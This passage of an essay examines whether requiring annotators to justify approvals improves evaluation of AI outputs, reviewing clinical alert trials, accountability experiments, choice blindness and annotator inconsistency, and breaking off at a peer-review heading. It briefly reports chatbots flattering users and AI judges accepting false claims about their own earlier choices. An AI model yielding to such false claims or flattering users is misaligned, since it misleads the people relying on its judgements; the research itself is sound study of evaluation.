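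It is harder to say whether clinicians also became better at telling who needed antibiotics. The main result counts only visits for conditions where the guidelines advise against antibiotics, and it excludes patients whose other illnesses might change that advice, so almost every refusal is correct. A clinician who had become reluctant to prescribe antibiotics to anyone would score as well as one who had learned to pick out the right patients. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to count patients who should have had antibiotics and didn't get them.

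The pilot team looked for such patients by examining the records of people who came back with a bacterial infection within 30 days. Eighteen of these return visits followed a consultation without an antibiotic prescription, and the team judged that an earlier antibiotic might have helped in eight of them. None of those eight patients died or had a long hospital stay, and the cases were spread evenly across the groups. This is reassuring about the clinic's overall drop in prescribing, but it is little evidence about whether requiring justifications harms patients, because the requirement made no detectable difference to prescribing in the pilot.

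Clinicians could also have avoided the alert by recording a different diagnosis, such as sinusitis, for which antibiotics are sometimes appropriate. Prescribing would then appear to improve while patients received the same drugs. The pilot team checked for this and saw no sign of it. The share of respiratory visits with a diagnosis that rules out antibiotics rose slightly, from 26.0% to 28.7%, whereas evasion would have lowered it. Evaluators of AI outputs may also be able to avoid giving reasons, for example by marking an output "unclear" if that category needs no explanation.

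### After the requirement ended

The researchers then switched off all three measures and followed the clinicians for another 12 months, which included 7,489 relevant visits, according to *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre. Healio (2017), a medical news site, gives the rates of inappropriate prescribing. Its end-of-trial rates differ slightly from those in the original analysis.

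| Measure | End of the trial | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Comparison with peers | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |

Prescribing rose most among the clinicians who no longer had to justify it. Their advantage over the control group shrank from about 8 points to less than 2, partly because the control group kept improving.

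This fits a moved threshold better than improved discrimination. If writing reasons had taught clinicians to recognise when antibiotics are useless, most of the benefit should have lasted, since they wouldn't have forgotten it within a year. The effect of extra effort, by contrast, should fade once the alert that requires it is switched off. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people can also fall out of the habit of pausing to think. Still, an organisation that hopes to train evaluators by having them write reasons for a few months shouldn't count on the effect lasting after the requirement ends.

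### What the clinicians wrote

Later pilot studies used the same kind of alert for opioids, risky combinations of drugs and unnecessary tests in older patients. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* covers all 560 reasons that clinicians gave. The reasons averaged 28.7 characters, about the length of "has tried 4 other therapies". Some were a single word, such as "anxiety" or "discussed". Others described the treatments that had failed or a plan to reduce the dose.

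Clinicians gave a reason for 76% of the opioid alerts, but for only 42% of those about drug combinations and 21% of those about tests. In the other cases, they went ahead and let the computer record that they had given no justification. Being named in the record evidently wasn't usually enough to make them give a reason, at least for tests.

Three physicians rated whether each reason showed that the decision was medically appropriate. They classed 65% as uncertain and had to discuss 70% before settling on a rating. They saw only the reasons, without the rest of each patient's record, so a short note could have come from a careful decision. But reasons this brief give little sign that writing them made clinicians weigh the evidence again.

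These texts come only from clinicians who went ahead with the order. Clinicians who reconsidered and cancelled after an alert didn't have to write anything, so there are no written reasons from the cases in which the requirement did the most good. The same would happen with AI outputs if only approvals needed a justification, because an evaluator who noticed a mistake while trying to explain an approval could switch to a rejection and leave the box empty.

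## When having to answer for a judgement improves it

The clinicians in the antibiotic trial knew that colleagues could read their reasons in the patient's record. People who expect a reader have to consider whether their reasons will be convincing. Psychologists use the term "accountability" for the expectation of having to explain one's judgement to someone else. The effort of writing can shift an evaluator's approval threshold, but accountability might also improve discrimination, because an evaluator who expects questions has a motive to examine the output more closely.

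Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) found 266 experiments on accountability from 2016 or earlier. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research up to that point and asked when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Research in this area suggests that accountability helps most when people know before they judge that they will have to explain themselves, don't know what their audience thinks, and expect questions about how they reached the judgement. Researchers still dispute the last condition.

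A typical experiment compares people who must answer for whatever judgement they reach with people who answer to nobody. For evaluators of model outputs, this would mean comparing a requirement to give reasons for both approvals and rejections with no requirement. It doesn't show how either would compare with a rule that only rejections need reasons.

### Knowing before judging

Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, gave people a stranger's answers to 16 items from a personality test and asked them to predict the stranger's answers to 16 more. The researchers promised one group anonymity. A second group learned before seeing any answers that they would have to justify their predictions, and a third group learned this only after seeing them.

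The people who knew from the start that they would have to justify their judgements predicted more accurately than either of the other groups and were more realistic about how often they were right. Those who found out late had read the same answers, but without expecting to justify their conclusions. Accountability therefore seems to work by changing how people read the evidence, which it can't do once they have finished reading.

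An annotator who has worked for a week under a rule requiring reasons always knows in advance that they will have to give them. The result matters more for organisations that ask for reasons only occasionally, such as when someone disputes a label. If evaluators don't know they may be asked, the request comes too late to improve the label.

It also matters whether people write their reasons before or after committing to an opinion. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their opinions on capital punishment, affirmative action, university tuition and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some expected to remain anonymous, while others expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, as conservative, or not at all. In each group, some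 people wrote down their thoughts before marking their opinions on a scale, and the rest did so afterwards.

Two scorers rated the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric would score 1. Someone who felt that certain crimes call for it, but worried about executing an innocent person, would score 3. The scale for opinions also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more liberal views.

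| Expected to answer to | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, opinion first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People who wrote down their thoughts before marking an opinion, and who knew nothing about their audience, had the most complex thoughts. They tried to anticipate a critic's objections, which Tetlock and colleagues call preemptive self-criticism. When people had already marked an opinion, accountability made their thoughts simpler as they looked for reasons why they were right.

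These differences between accountable and anonymous people are modest, at most about half a point on a seven-point scale. More complex thinking isn't necessarily more correct, and opinions about capital punishment can't be marked right or wrong. People who marked their opinions first may also have thought carefully beforehand, since the researchers saw only what they wrote afterwards. Still, an annotation form that asks for the verdict before the reasons collects those reasons when people are most inclined to defend themselves. Putting the text box first seems an easy improvement, but whether it helps depends on who will read the reasons.

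### Not knowing what the audience thinks

People who wrote first and expected to meet a liberal gave more liberal opinions than the anonymous group (5.49 against 4.80), while those who expected a conservative gave more conservative ones (4.37). Agreeing with the audience leaves fewer objections to answer, so people can do that instead of criticising their own thinking.

Only people who wrote first shifted noticeably toward their audience's views, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected people to shift automatically, whether or not they had time to think. The researchers concluded that those who wrote first had tried to see the issue from the audience's point of view and had partly persuaded themselves. Writing first encouraged self-criticism when the audience's views were unknown, but conformity when they were known. Asking annotators to write before they choose could therefore backfire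 if they know their audience's views.

Experienced professionals can also conform. In *Do the Right Thing* (1999), Brown put staff from several advertising agencies through a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warn that intelligence analysts may become sycophants if their careers depend on pleasing politicians. Annotators can also flatter their reviewers, much as chatbots flatter users.

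Conformity isn't harmful if the audience is right. The antibiotic trial was designed to get clinicians to follow the official advice. If an annotator guesses what a knowledgeable reviewer would say about a medical answer, that guess may well be a better label than the annotator's own opinion.

An organisation may not notice when the reviewer is wrong. NVIDIA, for example, kept the scores that agreed best. If all the annotators on such a project were trying to please the same reviewer, their scores would agree more closely because they reflected one person's opinion, and anyone who measured label quality by agreement would conclude that the labels had improved.

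### When more thought makes a judgement worse

Accountability can do harm even under favourable conditions. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked students to predict the grade average of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some also read irrelevant details about him, such as that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and called himself cheerful. At least 80% of a separate group of students had judged each detail useless for predicting grades. Others read additional relevant evidence that either supported or contradicted what his study hours suggested.

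The table shows how far, on average, the predictions were from 3.0, the typical grade average at the university. A larger number means the students drew a stronger conclusion from what they had read.

| What students knew about Robert | Anonymous | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant details | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and supporting evidence | 0.67 | 0.78 |
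| Study hours and contradicting evidence | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Irrelevant details weakened all the students' predictions, though they should have had no effect. They weakened the predictions of accountable students most, because these students expected to have to explain themselves and searched the details for meaning. One decided that Robert must be emotionally unstable, and so probably a poor student, because he had never dated anyone for more than two months. Accountable students also made more use of the relevant evidence, but they were no better at telling it apart from the irrelevant details.

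This experiment met all three conditions. The students knew about the interview before they read anything, didn't know the interviewer's opinions, and expected to be asked what information they had used. These conditions make people more likely to think carefully, but that helps only on tasks where careful thought leads to better judgements.

A chatbot's reply contains plenty of details like Robert's tennis, which may include a polite opening, tidy headings and three examples where one would do. An evaluator who has spotted a false claim might reject the reply at once if nobody would ask why. One who has to explain the decision in full might weigh the headings against the false claim and choose "slightly worse" instead of "much worse". An effect found in predictions about students may not carry over to judgements of text, but the risk is a reason to ask evaluators about particular faults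 rather than for a general account of their thinking.

Accountable students didn't stay closer to the average in every row of the table, as they would have if they had just been cautious, so the results don't look like a simple change of threshold. Other experiments are harder to interpret. In *The Impact of Accountability on Judgments of Ethical Decisions*, Silva and Simões asked 251 people to judge other people's ethically dubious decisions. Those who had to answer for their reasoning were more severe than the rest, but only for decisions with certain kinds of consequences. Their severity could reflect either better judgement or a higher threshold.

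Tetlock and Mellers point out that when good and bad cases look alike, pressure can change only which mistakes people make. For example, an annotator may be unable to tell whether a legal citation is genuine and have no way to look it up. Expecting a reviewer's questions may make the annotator more nervous about approving the answer, but it won't help them tell whether the citation exists.

### Answering for the process or for the result

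People can answer for how they reached a judgement (process accountability) or for whether it turned out to be right (outcome accountability). A contractor that grades annotators' written reasons uses process accountability, and one that checks their labels against known answers uses outcome accountability.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that laboratory research has mostly favoured process accountability over outcome accountability. People who had to explain their process searched for information more thoroughly, gave more realistic probabilities and were less inclined to keep putting money into a failing project. One proposed explanation is that demanding correct answers puts people under stress without telling them how to find those answers.

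De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found a limit to this advantage. In three studies, people judged something from several clues. Process accountability consistently led to better judgements than outcome accountability when the clues simply added up, as they would if an evaluator gave a summary separate points for accuracy, coverage and clarity. The advantage didn't extend to tasks where the clues interacted. For example, a confident tone improves a correct reply but makes a false one more dangerous, so no fixed number of points for confidence would be right.

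De Langhe and colleagues attribute the difference to how people solve the two kinds of task. Having to explain the process improves analytical thinking, in which people work out how much weight to give each clue. It doesn't change the more holistic kind, in which they compare a new case with ones they remember. An experienced editor who recognises a bad essay from having read hundreds may therefore gain little from having to explain how.

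Because these studies compare two kinds of accountability, the result could mean that answering for the process helped or that answering for the outcome hurt. Patil and colleagues raise two further doubts about the laboratory evidence. Participants usually weren't told what counted as a good process, so they had to think of one that any critic would accept. Employees usually know which procedure is approved and can follow it even when it is bad. The experiments may also have treated the two groups differently. People who answered for their process typically expected an interview, which suggests someone values their views, while many of those who answered for outcomes were only offered a bonus.

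A much longer test had the opposite result. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports on a ten-month forecasting tournament with 1,850 participants and 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. The researchers trained everyone in good forecasting practice and randomly assigned them to one of three systems of accountability. One group answered only for accuracy. Another answered for process, with scores based half on measures of diligence and half on how useful other forecasters found its written reasons. A hybrid group answered equally for accuracy and process.

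The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the stated probabilities. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions gets 0.5. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.277, the hybrid group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. The gap between the groups' individual forecasters was smaller, and it appeared mainly on questions from later in the tournament.

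Forecasters with no accountability did much worse than a group accountable for outcomes, scoring 0.411 against 0.282. This is weaker evidence because, as Chang and colleagues concede, the two groups weren't well matched. The group without accountability also hadn't received the training, although training made no significant difference among forecasters accountable for outcomes.

The process group wrote more persuasive reasons. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing one, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group's reasons. But when readers changed their forecasts, the process group's reasons improved their accuracy no more than the outcome group's did.

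These findings conflict less than they seem to. The laboratory participants made a series of judgements in a short session, while the forecasters had ten months to learn from their mistakes. Every question in the tournament eventually had a definite answer, and Chang and colleagues leave open whether outcome accountability would work as well with less feedback.

Many evaluators of model outputs get little feedback of this kind. If the output is a program with good tests or the answer to a sum, an organisation can tell them whether they were right. For an essay or a piece of advice, the nearest thing to an outcome is whether their label matched the reviewer's or the other annotators'. Rewarding that match would be outcome accountability in name, but it would encourage evaluators to work out what a known audience thinks. Where correct answers exist, the tournament's hybrid system looks more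 promising, since its forecasters were individually about as accurate as the outcome group's, and their reasons were nearly as persuasive as the process group's.

### When an AI has already given its opinion

Many evaluators now see an AI's opinion before they give their own. A programmer reviewing a pull request may find Copilot's comments already there. Accountability could make the programmer check those comments more carefully, because "Copilot found nothing wrong" is a poor answer if the code later fails. But the programmer could also use Copilot's opinion as a defence, particularly if the organisation recommends consulting it. Patil and colleagues describe the general version of this problem, in which employees who are held accountable for their process follow accepted practice and then use it to excuse bad results.

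The kind of accountability seems to matter here too. In a flight simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), as summarised by Chang and colleagues, pilots who answered for outcomes improvised better when conditions changed than pilots who answered for their process. An evaluator similarly has to depart from routine when a usually reliable AI makes a mistake, but the parallel is loose because improvising in a cockpit and noticing wrong advice are different skills.

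An AI can also supply reasons along with its verdict. Tetlock and Mellers list greater susceptibility to plausible but wrong reasoning among the perverse effects of accountability. This would be a serious problem for evaluators who have to justify approvals, because a fluent argument from an AI gives them the justification they need. They could copy it or, less deliberately, come to believe it while looking for something to write.

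Organisations could ask evaluators to decide before they see the AI's opinion. This would protect their independence, but the people who marked an opinion first in the 1989 experiment then defended it. Evaluators might likewise dismiss a correct objection from the AI. If they instead wrote down possible faults first, without a verdict, they would avoid committing themselves too early.

### An annotator whose reasons a reviewer may read

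Suppose a contractor requires annotators to write two sentences about every choice and tells them before they start that a reviewer will read some of these. This meets the condition that people know in advance they will have to explain their judgements, and it does so for approvals as well as rejections. If only rejections needed reasons, an annotator leaning towards approval would have no reason to anticipate a critic's questions.

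New annotators know the written guidelines but not what their reviewer will think of a particular reply. After a few weeks of having work returned, they may have learned that this reviewer likes long answers or dislikes refusals. They can then save effort by giving the verdict they expect the reviewer to want. The contractor can't keep its guidelines secret, since annotators need to know, for example, that accuracy matters more than tone. But it can rotate reviewers and avoid showing annotators anyone else's verdict on the reply they are judging.

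The condition about process is only partly met, because the reviewer reads reasons but the contractor may decide whom to keep by how often their labels agree with other people's. Annotators who know this have more reason to worry about standing out than about reasoning badly. Insecure work can also make people defensive. Tetlock and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers put the most additional money into a failing policy when their jobs were at risk and they faced a sceptical board. An annotator in a similar position may find it safer to defend a doubtful label than to withdraw it.

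The annotators' accountability is also much weaker than in most of the experiments. Tetlock's participants expected to talk to someone and to have the conversation recorded. An annotator who writes hundreds of justifications a week and hears back about two of them may reasonably conclude that nobody reads them. Reviewers could give annotators more reason to expect questions by sometimes asking about an approval. Annotators might not mind this much. In the 1989 experiment, the people who expected a conversation were more nervous than the anonymous group, but they also said they were having more fun.

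## When reasons are invented after the verdict

An annotator approves reply A in the Einstein example and writes "it corrects the myth that he failed maths". A reviewer can confirm that the reply corrects the myth, but not that the correction influenced the approval. The annotator may have liked the reply's friendly tone, approved it, and noticed the correction only when looking for something to write. That would be rationalisation, which means justifying a verdict with reasons that played no part in reaching it.

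A rationalisation can be true and even an excellent reason for the verdict. It is a rationalisation only because the annotator thought of it too late to influence the decision.

Other cases look the same as rationalisation on the form. If the annotator knew that the tone had decided the verdict but wrote about the myth to impress the reviewer, that would be a lie, whereas people who rationalise usually believe what they write. If the annotator noticed the correction while reading and approved the reply partly because of it, the reason is true, even if the annotator put it into words only when filling in the form.

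A mistaken report of one's own thinking is a false belief about how one reached a verdict, such as "the tone made no difference to me". An annotator could be wrong about that and still give a reason that had mattered. An annotator can also rationalise without reporting on their thinking, for example by writing "it corrects the myth", which is a claim about the reply. An annotator who was won over by the tone but sincerely writes "I chose it because it corrects the myth" is both rationalising and giving a mistaken report of their thinking.

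### Switching the verdict or removing the reason

Researchers cannot directly observe whether a reason guided a choice, so they test this by experiment. They can lead people to believe they chose the option they had rejected, then ask them why they chose it. If people defend the switched choice as readily and in the same terms as a real one, a convincing defence is poor evidence that its reasons guided the choice. A justification such as "clear and helpful" is weak evidence even without such an experiment, because an evaluator could write it about either reply.

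Researchers could also test the stated reason by cutting the correction out of reply A and seeing whether evaluators still approve it. If approvals don't fall, the correction wasn't needed for approval.

Neither test is conclusive. An evaluator who had two sufficient reasons to approve a reply would still approve it after the feature behind one of them was removed, even though both reasons had counted. Researchers usually show the original and altered replies to different people, because someone who has read the original can't forget it. They can then measure how much a feature matters on average, but not whether one person's reason was invented. In the other test, someone who defends a switched choice may be seeing real merits in it for the first time. That test shows that people can produce reasons on demand, but it doesn't show that they always do.

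### People who couldn't say what had influenced them

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair furthest to the right almost four times as often as the pair furthest to the left, but none of them mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly, nearly all of them denied that position had made any difference.

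In another of their experiments, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. The cuts changed the students' ratings of the extract's emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of those who had read about the crib said that description had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read the descriptions predicted almost the same effects that the readers reported. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their reactions with general theories about what would plausibly cause them, which an outsider can apply just as well.

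Their experiment on a teacher with a European accent is the closest to judging model outputs. Some students watched a video in which he acted warm, and others watched one in which he acted cold. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Those who saw the cold version then said that these features had made them dislike him, which reversed cause and effect. An evaluator who likes a reply's tone could come to think the reply is accurate, and then sincerely give accuracy as the reason for approving it.

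Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports. They also acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that people may have been right that something else influenced them more. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 philosophy article, argues that the stocking case doesn't discredit introspection. On its account, sceptics fault people for failing to report the psychological causes of their decision-making, when the proper target of introspection is the decision-making process itself.

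The most serious challenge comes from a larger set of experiments in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Observers who had seen all of a participant's choices judged the weights less accurately than the participant did, so participants weren't just inferring their reasons from their behaviour.

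Many people in the studies of homes used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations remained high (0.75 and 0.82) without these people. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. The experiments also gave them a short list of labelled attributes, whereas the shoppers had to think of the influence themselves, and few people would have suspected it. Evaluators who work through a checklist covering accuracy, completeness and tone are probably more like the home hunters, while those who approve a long reply because it seems good may be more like the shoppers.

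### Defending a choice that someone else made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) ran the best-known test that switches people's verdicts, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, they handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Three times per person, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

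People noticed 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when switches they identified afterwards are included. They were no more likely to catch a switch between quite different faces than one between similar faces. Independent raters found the reasons people gave for switched choices as specific, emotional and confident as the reasons for real ones. Some reasons for switched choices could not have been the original ones, because they praised a feature that only the wrong face had. Others described the face the person had picked, as when someone praised a woman's smile although the woman in the switched photo wasn't smiling.

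The researchers call this choice blindness. It occurred even though they had told participants beforehand to expect to give reasons for some choices. The experiment can't show whether that expectation made people choose more carefully, because all participants had it and there was no correct face to choose.

*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* replicated the effect in Singapore, using a computerised version in which people typed their reasons. They noticed 16.9% of the switches at the time. Explaining a choice also moved people's preferences towards the face they believed they had chosen, whether or not the researchers had switched it. The shift lasted for minutes but not for days or weeks. Evaluators who justify an approval may therefore become a little more attached to it, at least briefly.

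Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with chatbot replies. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of replies and wrote reasons for half of their choices. Four times per worker, the page asking for reasons showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice. Language models sorted these 200 reasons by what they referred to, with some human checking.

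| What the worker wrote | Share of switched choices |
|---|---|
| Said that this wasn't the reply they had chosen | 9% |
| Gave a reason that fitted the reply they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave a reason that fitted the reply on the screen | 21% |
| Gave general praise that fitted either reply | 35.5% |

One worker had picked a reply explaining that Lucifer is associated with the morning star because of the planet Venus. The page then replaced it with a rival reply that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the worker praised that reply as "specific and accurate". When workers didn't notice a switch, the reasons they gave were as long as genuine ones and took as long to write, so a reviewer couldn't have used length or writing time to tell them apart.

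The table also gives evidence against the bleakest interpretation. Reasons that fitted the real choice outnumbered those that fitted the substitute, even though the real choice was no longer on the screen. Many workers evidently remembered something about their original reasons and wrote it down without objecting to the switch. The pairs may also have been unusually close, since the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. On many annotation platforms, both replies stay visible, which should make a switch easier to notice.

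Perhaps people notice the switches but don't mention them. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured people's pupils during similar tasks, because pupils widen when someone is surprised. Participants' pupils widened after switched choices whether or not they said anything. Some participants also later identified switches they hadn't mentioned at the time. The researchers conclude that people mostly hesitate to speak up. The later reports are weaker evidence than the pupil measurements, because the researchers had already revealed the trick and participants could have guessed. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* tested whether a tendency to go along with social demands explained the effect and found no support.

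If Grassi and colleagues are right, people know their own choices better than the original experiment suggested. But participants who noticed the switch and still defended the wrong picture gave reasons that hadn't guided their choice, out of politeness or a wish to oblige rather than self-deception. Either way, someone reading only the written reasons would be misled.

Wu also told 15 AI judges, without pressuring them, that they had preferred the reply they had just rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. However, the judges could still look up their earlier reasoning in the conversation. When Wu had them initially state only their choice, without reasons, four of the 15 became significantly easier to mislead. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false claims rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. For these four models, the written reasons served as a record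 of what they had chosen, which is useful even if it doesn't show that the reasons produced the choice.

### Annotators without a settled opinion

An annotator may also have no stable judgement to explain. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public datasets for people who had rated the same thing twice. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which one person's two scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

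The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, where the annotator had no real opinion and gave a number because the task required one. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people assemble on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. One annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These proportions don't show how common either problem is among all ratings, because the researchers had selected cases that were already inconsistent. They also had to infer the causes from the ratings, since they didn't analyse any written reasons.

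In the other dataset, PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues picked pairs of prompts they considered equivalent but differently worded, and found that 16.7% of annotators' ratings of these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different words.

The less consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Excluding highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, because an annotator who rated everything 100 would be perfectly consistent. Such ratings could explain some of the link between consistency and severity. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

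A constructed preference differs from a rationalisation. If the annotator had written "balanced" beside the 87 and "evasive" beside the 54, both reasons could have been true accounts of what mattered at the time. The developer could also have learned from them that the annotator was applying two standards, which the scores alone don't show. But no reason could explain why an ordinary greeting deserves 10 one day and 100 another. Requiring a justification there would force the annotator to invent one, unless the form also accepted "I have no strong view".

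### When the reasons come first

Asking for reasons before the verdict prevents rationalisation in the strict sense, because the reasons can influence the result. That influence isn't always good. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The ratings of students who had analysed the jams correlated with the experts' at only 0.11, compared with 0.55 for the other group.

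One explanation is that the students wrote down what was easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam was, and then rated the jams to match. Their reasons did agree closely with their ratings. In a second study, 243 students chose university courses, and those who had analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion.

The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* objects that most students in the jam study tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they may have been describing fading memories. In an early version of the study, five students wrote about each jam straight after tasting it, and their ratings were closer to the experts'. That sample is too small to show much, but the experiment is worth repeating. An evaluator who can reread the output while writing depends less on memory.

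Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that a changed opinion needn't be worse and might be better informed, but they argue that people often form satisfactory preferences without analysing them. Agreement with experts is also a debatable standard for whether someone likes a jam. The risk for evaluators is greatest in judgements that resemble taste, such as whether a poem is moving. If the question is whether a date is right, the easiest reason to put into words is probably also the one that should decide the answer.

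Expecting to justify a choice can change it. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, studied how people choose between two products when a third is added. Suppose one laptop is cheap and another is powerful. Adding a third that is slightly less powerful than the second and costs more makes the second more popular, because it is now clearly better than one of the alternatives. An option also tends to become more popular when the addition makes it a compromise between two extremes. Simonson found that both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others. They seem to have chosen an option because it was the easiest to defend, so the defence wasn't a rationalisation.

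In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found that the first effect typically disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room instead of reading numerical scores. Chatbot replies don't come with such scores, and a comparison of two replies has no third option. But an evaluator who expects to justify a choice might favour merits that are easy to point to, such as a longer list or an extra citation.

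### Reasons against one's own answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested which kinds of reasons improve calibration. People are well calibrated if, when they say they are 70% sure, they are right about 70% of the time. The researchers asked people general knowledge questions with two possible answers, and how sure they were of each answer. People are usually too confident, but in the first experiment they became noticeably more realistic when they had to list reasons for and against both answers before choosing.

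In the second experiment, people chose an answer first. Some then wrote a reason supporting it, some wrote a reason against it, and others wrote one of each. Only writing a reason against the answer improved calibration. Writing a supporting reason did not help, presumably because people had already thought of what favoured their choice. Hoch reported a similar difference in 1985 among business students predicting how their job searches would go.

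This result is awkward for a rule that evaluators must justify approvals, because asking them "why is this output good?" invites the kind of reason that didn't help. Asking "what is the best reason to reject this output?" would be closer to the version that helped. The main limitation is that the second experiment made people more realistic about answers they had already given, but didn't make the answers more accurate. A form that records only approval or rejection would capture that benefit only if evaluators could still change the verdict or mark it as uncertain.

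### Does justifying approvals only add rationalisation?

A critic of the two-sided requirement could use these experiments to argue as follows:

1. Evaluators usually decide to approve an output before they compose a reason for approving it.
2. They often don't know what led them to that decision.
3. They can produce a plausible reason anyway, and could have done so for the opposite verdict.
4. Many of the reasons they write for approvals are therefore rationalisations.
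5. A reason that played no part in a verdict can't have improved it.
6. For those approvals, requiring a reason therefore adds text and improves nothing.

Whether evaluators decide before they write depends partly on the form, which can ask for observations before the verdict. Whether they know what led them to a decision depends on the task, as the contrast between the stockings and the rented homes suggests. The claim that people can defend either verdict has the most direct support, although about a third of the reasons Wu collected for switched choices fitted the worker's real choice. The first four steps are therefore plausible for quick, overall impressions but doubtful for verdicts based on explicit checks.

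The last step is the weakest, because requiring a reason can make annotators check more carefully even when the reason they write isn't why they approved. Suppose an annotator knows that the form will ask for a reason, so they reread reply A, look up Einstein's school record, find nothing wrong and approve. Then, in a hurry, they write "friendly and encouraging". That reason is a rationalisation, since the friendliness played no part in the approval. But the annotator checked the facts only because they expected to have to give a reason, and they would have rejected the reply if they had found an error.

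In Tetlock and Kim's experiment, people made more accurate predictions when they knew in advance that they would have to justify them, which suggests that expecting to give reasons can improve a judgement. But the studies of the jam tasters and Simonson's shoppers show that giving reasons, or expecting to, can also make a judgement worse. Finding that evaluators invent their reasons therefore doesn't settle whether requiring reasons is worthwhile.

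An organisation could test whether requiring reasons improves its evaluators' verdicts by using outputs whose correct verdicts it already knows. It would randomly assign the evaluators to three groups: one that never has to give reasons, one that knows from the start that it must justify both approvals and rejections, and one that learns this only after giving a verdict, which it may then change. Each person in the last group could judge only one output, so that the request stays a surprise. If the evaluators who knew from the start were more accurate than both other groups, expecting to write reasons would have improved their judgement, even if most of their reasons failed the removal test. If the surprised evaluators corrected many of their own mistakes, writing the reasons would have helped.

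The invented reasons would still be unsafe to use for other purposes, even if the verdicts improved. A developer who read "friendly and encouraging" beside a thousand approvals might conclude that evaluators reward friendliness, when they had been checking facts. A generative reward model trained on those reasons could learn the same mistake.

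## Whether readers can tell good reasons from bad: evidence from peer review

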